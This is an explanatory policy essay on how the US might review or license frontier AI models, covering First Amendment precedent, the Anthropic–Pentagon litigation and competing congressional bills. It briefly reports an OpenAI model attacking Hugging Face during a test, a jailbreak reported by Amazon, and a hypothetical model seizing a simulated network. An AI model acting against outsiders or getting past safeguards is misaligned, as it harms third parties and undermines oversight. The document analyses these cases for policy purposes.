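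The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions could stop research the country needs to prepare for outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would rather invest in safer facilities and training. The older rules relied largely on lists of pathogens, but under the new one, reviewers judge what an experiment might produce. That covers dangers missing from the lists, but reviewers may disagree about the same experiment. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) therefore urges agencies to adopt transparent criteria with defined terms.

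Most of this does not apply to a laboratory that takes no federal money. The policy "strongly" encourages such laboratories to set up similar reviews, and says that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money later. A university that receives federal life-science money must also report risky work that others fund. Trump's 2025 order asked for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, along with a proposal to Congress if officials lacked the necessary powers. More than a year later, a footnote in the new policy says that stopping all such research would take a new statute, and leaves the options to a working group.

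Federal law requires private laboratories that handle certain listed pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, to register with the Federal Select Agent Program, regardless of who funds the work. The program controls who may possess, use or transfer these materials, but it doesn't control what scientists may publish about them.

The 2026 policy contains little about AI. It bans purely computational work, including designing a new virus, only if the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. A White House group will monitor developments that combine biology and AI, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. If a model designs a more dangerous virus, the funding ban applies once someone seeks federal money to make it.

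### Reaching a privately funded company

Funding conditions work on universities because universities need the grants. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, such conditions even gave American officials some influence over Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam, whose contract required it to follow NIH policies. The leading AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers. The government could make safety reviews a condition of its own purchases, as Arnold & Porter expected, but a developer might decide it can do without those sales. Anthropic released Fable and Mythos 5 while still fighting the Pentagon over its supply-chain designation.

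An AI company has even less reason to follow government advice. The biosecurity board could delay two papers because the journals were willing to wait, and because virologists who ignore the government's experts may have trouble getting their next grant. An AI company can release its own product without an editor's approval, and it loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors with each week of delay. OpenAI did hold back GPT-5.6 when officials asked, but it had just seen what happened to Fable. Fouchier likewise applied for his license only after the Dutch government insisted on one.

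A secrecy statute avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the developer's consent or need for money. Congress could define restricted data fairly easily because it concerned one narrow subject, and most Americans who knew much about that subject in the 1940s and 1950s worked for the government. But knowledge about frontier models is spread across private companies in several countries, and most of it has ordinary uses. A law that made it all secret would cover much of computer science.

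The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some of what AI models write. If a model generated a new warhead design for a user, the design would seem to fit the Act's definition of restricted data, even if the developer had trained the model only on public documents. The developer would have good reason to block such answers, but could still release the model.

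## When review becomes censorship

The 1979 order that stopped *The Progressive* from printing its H-bomb article was a prior restraint, the form of censorship that American courts distrust most. Officials can test a car's brakes before it goes on sale but can't review a newspaper's editorials before publication. An AI model resembles both the car and the newspaper because it can break into computer networks and answer questions about politics. Whether reviewing a model is a safety check or censorship therefore depends on what officials look for and what they do if they find it.

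### When the government may license speech

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down a scandalous newspaper as a public nuisance. Jay Near's Minneapolis paper had published viciously antisemitic articles accusing local officials of protecting gangsters. The officials could sue him for libel afterwards, but the state couldn't stop him from publishing. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as blocking publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime.

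In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraint. Justice Potter Stewart, in the majority, wanted proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country.

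The government can sometimes license speech, but only with strict safeguards. Maryland required theaters to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected, and must either grant the license or go to court within a short, fixed time. The court must then decide promptly.

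A drug company has to prove its case to the FDA and, if it loses, sue. When the government reviews speech before publication, those burdens generally fall on the government instead, so if releasing a model counts as speech, Congress can't simply copy the FDA.

The Court has also limited how much discretion a licensing official can have. Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor decide who could put newspaper racks on city property, guided by little more than the mayor's view of the public interest. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court held that a newspaper could challenge this arrangement without first applying for a permit. An official with that much discretion can punish a hostile paper and give an innocent reason, and a paper may soften its coverage to keep its racks. But the rule covers only permits closely tied to expression, so it doesn't apply to building permits, for example.

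In a 2002 case about rallies in Chicago's parks, the Court held that permit rules that apply regardless of what people say don't need all of Freedman's safeguards. The rules must still give officials adequate standards, and applicants must be able to go to court.

Officials can also censor without a licensing law. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young readers. It couldn't ban a book, but it told distributors in its letters that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer would visit to ask what they had done about the lists. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated this as unconstitutional censorship.

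In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a similar claim against Maria Vullo, a former New York financial regulator. The NRA alleged that she had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. Officials can criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they can't use threats to suppress its views. (An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.)

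*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* are the most relevant precedents for the current review of AI models, because no law requires developers to take part. Kessler's remark in July about the "tools" his bureau could use against companies that ignored the process might help a developer show that officials had threatened it. But the developer would also have to show that the officials were trying to suppress speech. If officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 only because of its hacking ability, they may have coerced the company without censoring it.

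### Whether a model is speech

The question has different answers for a model's weights, its outputs, and the developer's choices about how it behaves.

In the encryption cases, including Daniel Bernstein's, judges who treated source code as speech relied on the fact that programmers read it. This reasoning fits model weights poorly, because nobody writes them by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads code. But researchers study weights, and a university group that publishes its own model's weights is sharing a scientific result.

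Even if weights are speech, the government could restrict them because of what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online. The order targeted what the program did on a computer, so it only had to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A limit on publishing the weights of a model that can take over company networks might pass this test, but a limit on all open-weight models almost certainly wouldn't.

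The argument for protecting a model's outputs can rest on the rights of the people who read them, even if the model has none. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read it, not those of the foreign authors. Someone who asks Fable about tax policy is likewise trying to get information, and a government ban on certain answers would limit what that person can read.

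In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify.

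She also let Garcia treat the app as a product, but only for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. It was an early ruling by one trial judge and does not bind other courts.

Some model outputs don't communicate anything to a person. A command that a model working on its own sends to copy a bank's password file is one example, and it hardly counts as speech just because it is text. If the model instead explains to a user how the attack works, the explanation looks much more like a technical manual, which the First Amendment usually protects.

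Developers have the best claim to First Amendment protection for their choices about what a model will say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. It sent both cases back for more analysis, but a majority said that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A developer that trains its model to present both sides of the abortion debate, or to refuse to write racist jokes, makes a similar choice.

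The comparison has limits, because the majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to determine which posts are hateful. Developers often can't predict what their own models will output. Some of their choices are also closer to engineering than to editing. A filter that stops a model from writing malware, for example, is a safety feature that expresses little or no opinion.

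Newer cases leave most of this open. In March 2026 a federal judge in California denied xAI's request to block a state law that requires developers to disclose what data they trained their models on. xAI appealed, and the state is defending the law as a way to inform the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A disclosure rule doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model, so even a final ruling might do little to settle how courts would treat licensing.

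The product and speech arguments can both be right about different parts of the same model. The government probably has the most freedom to regulate what a model can do to a computer and the least to regulate its political output.

### Hacking tests and bias tests

Suppose Congress required developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Reviewers put one model in a simulated company network with a single employee's password, and it takes control of the whole network. They find that a second model poses no hacking threat, so they ask it 50 questions about immigration, abortion and elections, and decide that it leans left. They refuse to approve either model.

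In the hacking case, the reviewers don't care about the model's opinions. A court might therefore treat the permit more like a building permit than a film license. If the court thought releasing a model was partly expressive, it would probably apply the test from the DVD case. Preventing attacks on banks and hospitals is clearly important, so there is a good chance the court would uphold the refusal.

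A review would be more vulnerable to a censorship challenge if the reviewers used a secret threshold, as the NSA does now. The developer couldn't check whether the reviewers had applied the same threshold to a competitor, and neither could a judge who saw only their conclusion. Courts can examine classified evidence in private, but they still need a written standard to apply.

A hacking review can also extend from a model's actions to its explanations. If reviewers required the model to stop explaining certain software flaws, they would be restricting its answers based on content. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny to a law against teaching specialized skills to foreign terrorist groups, but upheld it. That law covered only teaching done for or in coordination with those groups, whereas a ban on explaining flaws would affect every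 user, including people trying to fix the flaws.

The political review is much less likely to survive a court challenge. The *Freedman* safeguards separate unprotected material, such as obscenity, from everything else. Better procedures wouldn't help officials here, because a political opinion doesn't lose protection just by being one-sided. The majority in *Moody* said that a state can't interfere with private speech to impose "its own vision of ideological balance". A standard as vague as "biased" would also give reviewers the kind of discretion that the Court rejected in *Lakewood*. The government's main defense would be that a model's answers aren't speech, a question Conway left open. Even if a court accepted that defense, officials couldn't punish the developer for its own political views.

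Dangerous persuasion would be harder to classify, because a test could measure a harmful ability, such as talking people into sending money to a scammer, or something every political campaign tries to do, such as changing people's votes.

The Trump administration already has a policy on political bias in AI, but it applies only to what the government buys. Executive Order 14319 of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must make the vendor pay for removing a model if the agency cancels because the model broke these rules.

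The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. An agency that wants a neutral assistant for its staff needn't buy an opinionated one, and the developer can still sell that model to everyone else. The order says that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market. But the conditions the government can place on purchases and funding are limited too. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't require groups that received money to fight AIDS to adopt an official policy against prostitution, because the condition controlled what they said outside the program.

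A developer that wants federal sales may still find it easier to train one model for everybody and make it acceptable to the government. The order reduces this pressure by letting vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement through disclosure, such as by showing the agency the standing instructions they give the model. It would be much more serious if officials used the same principles to decide which models the public could have.

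### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The lawsuits over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic are also about purchasing, but they show how judges decide whether officials acted for security reasons or to punish a critic. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

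The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Congress requires challenges under one of those laws to go straight to an appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

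On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech.

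Lin found direct evidence in the government's statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The only written analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become hostile in the press.

The government's behavior also made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. Three days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos.

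The Pentagon's lawyers replied that a company's position in contract talks isn't speech. Lin, citing *Vullo*, rejected this because Anthropic had argued publicly about how the government should use AI. At a hearing, she had asked whether the government could cancel a contract purely to stop someone from criticizing the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Lin did not rule that the Pentagon must buy Claude, or that Claude's answers are speech. She expressly left Anthropic's separate claims of content and viewpoint discrimination undecided. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military customer faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). He also filed the only outside brief for the government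 listed on the docket in the Washington case. Employees of OpenAI and Google were among those supporting Anthropic in that case.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in that case. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can manipulate its product with good intentions. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a future version would refuse a military task.

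By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a Claude model already running on military systems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought control over new versions was enough, since the Pentagon would need updates. Lin had been less worried about new versions because the Pentagon tests each one before using it.

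Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company. But he found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion, according to the opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). In his view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term that the department considered essential.

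Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented but did not address the First Amendment question. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not restrictions that a supplier announces openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

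### How both rulings can stand

The two courts applied different laws. The law Lin applied covers only the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a supplier openly enforcing its contract is not an adversary. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2018 law the D.C. Circuit applied has no such limit. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

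The courts also reviewed different actions. Katsas considered only the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defense work. Lin also considered Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. As written, that ban would have stopped a defense contractor from using Claude in an unrelated civilian business.

The judges are harder to reconcile on motive, because they drew opposite conclusions from events in the same few weeks. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, but the Pentagon still awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In his view, the advocacy couldn't explain the exclusion. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had also been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a top-secret clearance,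 so the restrictions alone couldn't explain it either.

In late February, Anthropic refused the contract term and criticized the government's position in the same public statement, so the timing can't show whether officials were reacting to the refusal or the criticism. The scope of their response is better evidence, because a customer who dislikes a contract stops buying but doesn't usually order other companies to stop doing business with the seller. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore strongest for the broad orders of February 27.

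Her case is weaker for the narrower designation, which resembles the one the D.C. Circuit upheld. Michael's remark about the press supports her, since talking to reporters doesn't make a model easier to sabotage. But he also cited the restrictions, and a customer may reasonably trust a supplier less after a bitter negotiation. The outcome may have depended partly on the burden of proof. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted even without the speech, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that the speech caused the exclusion.

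For now Claude is barred from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the department, but not from the rest of the government (myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

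Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20. In California, Lin's permanent injunction was still in force in October, and neither side had taken a further step (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*).

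### Could officials use release review to punish critics?

This fear is hard to dismiss because Judge Lin found that this administration used national security powers to punish an AI developer for criticizing it. The Commerce Department sent its June letter to the same developer, and talk of an "attitude fix" during the negotiations adds to the suspicion.

But the letter came from a different department and followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak. Officials soon asked OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the administration, to hold back GPT-5.6. They also lifted the controls on Anthropic's models while its lawsuits against the Pentagon continued. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that the June letter was punishment, although dislike of Anthropic may have made officials more willing to send it.

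A developer that accused reviewers of retaliation would have some legal advantages that Anthropic didn't have in the Pentagon case. Katsas emphasized that the First Amendment didn't require the Pentagon to continue a contract it considered dangerous. The government couldn't rely on that argument if it blocked a release to the public, because it wouldn't be choosing its own supplier. A constitutional claim is also one of the few that a developer can still bring against a decision under export law.

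Proving the claim would be much harder. Lin had hostile social media posts, a memo and months of emails. A more careful official would leave no such record and could point to a classified test result that the developer has never seen. The official could also ask the developer to change the model and, if the developer refused, blame the refusal for the delay, much as the Pentagon blamed Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

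Favoritism would be even harder to challenge. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei claimed that Anthropic was out of favor partly because it had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. But Amodei had a stake in the dispute, and the Pentagon could have preferred OpenAI simply because OpenAI offered acceptable terms.

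If reviewers gave a friendly company quicker approval, a competitor could bring a First Amendment claim only if it could link its own treatment to its speech. If officials had acted under export law, the competitor couldn't sue merely because they had been inconsistent.

Developers may also avoid criticizing the government even if no official punishes them. In the California case, trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work in AI warned that the Pentagon's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Anthropic kept criticizing the government and suing it, but a smaller developer with one product and a few months of cash might keep quiet until officials had finished reviewing its model.

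## The bills that would create a regulator

Congress could answer many of these complaints with a law that states who reviews a model, against what standard and how quickly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members had put forward by December 4, 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

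Schiff gave his reasons in October, shortly after the companies signed their "morally binding" accord with Trump. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he said the industry had too much profit motive and "too much of a collective action problem" to police itself. A company that spends an extra month on safety can lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a careful company may want a rule that slows everyone equally.

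The proposals' treatment of state law has changed quickly. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

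This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills when Democrats take control. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that the effort will get some help from skeptical Republicans but will still be difficult, because Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

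### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the count includes both the first training run and any later "substantial modification." A developer therefore couldn't stay under the threshold by splitting a large amount of training into two rounds, but it could still build a dangerous model below it by training more efficiently.

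The heavier duties depend on how much a company and its affiliates have spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, gives thresholds of $50 million and $5 billion, although it describes the larger figure as revenue.

Covered companies would have to register, publish a safety framework, report incidents and undergo an outside audit every year. The Commerce Department would license the auditors, which would be private "independent verification organizations" subject to conflict-of-interest rules. A developer could release a model without approval, but the commerce secretary could suspend or limit one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison.

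All of this describes the July bill. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that keeps state laws if they are more protective, but she had not published the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the July bill, has not formally joined the revision. The thresholds and penalties may also change.

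Hashim and colleagues call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. An auditor would presumably spend much of its time checking whether a company follows its own framework. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September had asked that, at a minimum, the government set the standards instead of the companies. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, considers the bill's reliance on licensed verifiers one of its strengths. A verifier could change its tests with each new model, while Congress would be slow to correct a technical standard written into statute.

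### The SAFE AI Act

The sponsors of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. The June executive order covers only models that a developer plans to release, so testing before internal use would close one of its larger gaps.

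Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders, as an OpenAI model did when it attacked Hugging Face. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, limit the computing power and other inputs used to develop them, and require a set level of human oversight. These powers would let it effectively ban AI research that runs without people.

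*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties, "due process" for developers, and emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. It doesn't specify how long a review could take or where a developer could appeal. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for comments, so the details may not be final.

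The secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, or in September 2028 if Trump signed it in March 2027. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without most of the standards meant to guide the decision. Lutnick was in a similar position in June 2026, except that his legal authority was much less certain.

### One model under the MONITOR Act

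Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three bills that would require approval before release. Releasing a model without that approval would be illegal. Under the Trump administration's current approach, releasing a model without government approval is legal, though developers may fear the consequences, so Hashim and colleagues are only partly right to describe the requirement as formalizing that approach.

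Suppose a developer wants to sell hosted access to a new model that is very good at breaking into company networks. The developer must first work out whether the act covers the model, which is easier if the threshold is an amount of computing power than if it is a level of ability.

An independent verification organization would then test the model. Like FRONTIER, MONITOR relies on these organizations instead of having the government run the tests. The new regulator in the Commerce Department would receive the results and decide whether the developer may release the model. If the regulator refuses, the developer could presumably add safeguards and try again, as a drug company does after a complete response letter.

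If the regulator hasn't answered by March 1, the developer has to wait, even if the verifier found nothing wrong, unless the act treats silence as approval, as drug law did before 1962. A developer that releases the model without approval breaks the law, even if the regulator would have approved it. Similarly, Maryland convicted Ronald Freedman of showing a film without approval, though the censors would have passed it.

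The developer would therefore care a lot about the regulator's deadline, the right to appeal and the penalty for releasing a model early. Hashim and colleagues don't give any of these details for MONITOR, or its threshold. MONITOR would be a faster version of drug approval if it gave the regulator 30 days to decide and let developers go to court. Otherwise, officials would have the same discretion they had in June, plus a clear legal power to use it.

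### Approval or a power to block

Under the other two bills, a release can go ahead unless officials act to stop it. American merger law works this way. Two large companies that want to merge must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. If officials don't ask for more information or go to court, the companies can merge without a license.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
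|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What release requires | No approval, but the government can block | Government approval | Testing and compliance with federal standards; the secretary can block |
| If officials do nothing | The model comes out | The model waits | Depends on whether the tests must finish first |

Only MONITOR is licensing in the strict sense. SAFE comes close, because if evaluators had to finish testing before a release, they could delay it by working slowly. Evaluators would have much less leverage if the developer could release the model once it had given them access. The practical difference between the two bills may therefore depend on the wording about when testing ends.

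A power to block requires the government to make the case for blocking, which should help the power survive a First Amendment challenge. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, from June, went further in this direction. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to stop it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. A judge would then decide, as the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman*.

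But a power to block is useful only if officials find out in time, and an open-weight model can't be recalled once its weights are published. Congress could require approval for open-weight releases and only notice for hosted ones, although open-weight developers would object that this puts the heavier burden on the companies that share the most.

A fourth bill would allow recall without requiring any review before release. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the bill covers a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train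 and whose operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so the bill wouldn't have covered Fable in June unless officials counted it as part of an older system. The bill also might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. OpenAI had disclosed that attack two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

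The state laws let a developer release any model without approval if it meets their requirements. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents since the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026 it has allowed the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch, so this too is a power to block. It is the closest power in existing law to what FRONTIER and SAFE would create in Washington.

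### Other designs

Rasser, who wanted an "off-ramp" between doing nothing and shutting AI down, proposes a review agency created by statute. It would have 30 days for an ordinary review and 72 hours in an emergency. Officials gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to withdraw Fable. In 72 hours, the two sides could have rerun Amazon's demonstration on a few other models and found out whether Fable added anything, which was their main disagreement. But 72 hours is a long time if a model is attacking a hospital, so the agency might still need the power to act first and review afterwards.

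Another design is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that stockbrokers fund and that writes and enforces their rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions. An AI version could pay engineers industry salaries and rewrite its tests without waiting for Congress. It would also depend on the companies it polices. There are only about five leading AI developers, far fewer than there are brokerage firms, so each would help judge about four direct competitors.

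Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, favors FDA-style approval. Its appeal is that developers have to produce evidence about a model before anyone is exposed to it, so officials don't have to discover the danger themselves. Of the bills, MONITOR comes closest to this approach.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but with safeguards against favoritism, much as his company did on the night it lost Fable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* describes the more detailed outline he gave on November 30. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the companies. Amodei also suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model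 to develop its successor. The delay would apply to the company's own research, so customers might not notice it.

Amodei's proposal resembles SAFE more than MONITOR. It would bind his company, Anthropic, and its competitors. Whether people see that as the proposal's purpose or as a reason for suspicion depends on how much they trust Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks the proposal is too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and no regulator could license an exception.

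### Who would do the testing

All of these designs need people who can find out what a frontier model can do, and most of those people work for the companies. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. University researchers often depend on the companies for computing time, which affects what they study. A regulator may end up hiring from the industry, borrowing its equipment and accepting its view of which risks matter, which is regulatory capture even without corruption.

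CAISI also has to keep its staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, argues that a requirement to pass a review is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. An overworked regulator could clear models without adequate review to meet a deadline or, under an approval rule, leave them waiting. Either outcome would have been plausible during the stop-work order that Dean Ball described.

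FRONTIER and MONITOR try to get around the shortage by using private verifiers. A supporter of this approach argues in the Washington Examiner that Congress shouldn't just fund CAISI to run the tests, because the tests don't exist yet. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, similarly wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases. If several firms compete, one may invent a good way to detect deception or hidden abilities, and the government doesn't have to guess in advance which one.

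Verifiers may compete on leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many poor-quality ones. License conditions, conflict-of-interest rules, and letting the regulator assign a verifier to each model would help. FRONTIER's supporters want verifiers to be accountable for real-world results, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could go years without one.

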